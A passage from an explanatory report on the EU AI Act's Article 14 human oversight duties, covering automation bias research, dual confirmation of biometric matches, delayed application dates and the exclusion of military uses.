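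Awareness may not change much anyway. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the requirement is hard to enforce, because showing that someone relied too much on a machine often requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for many decisions. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. The Parliament Magazine article argues that the Act should require tests of human oversight.

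Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The separation is important, given how little a partner helped Skitka's students. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

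None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the technical standards, on quality management, had appeared. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures that support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

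Article 14 will not protect air defence crews on either date, because the Act excludes military, defence and national security uses (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).
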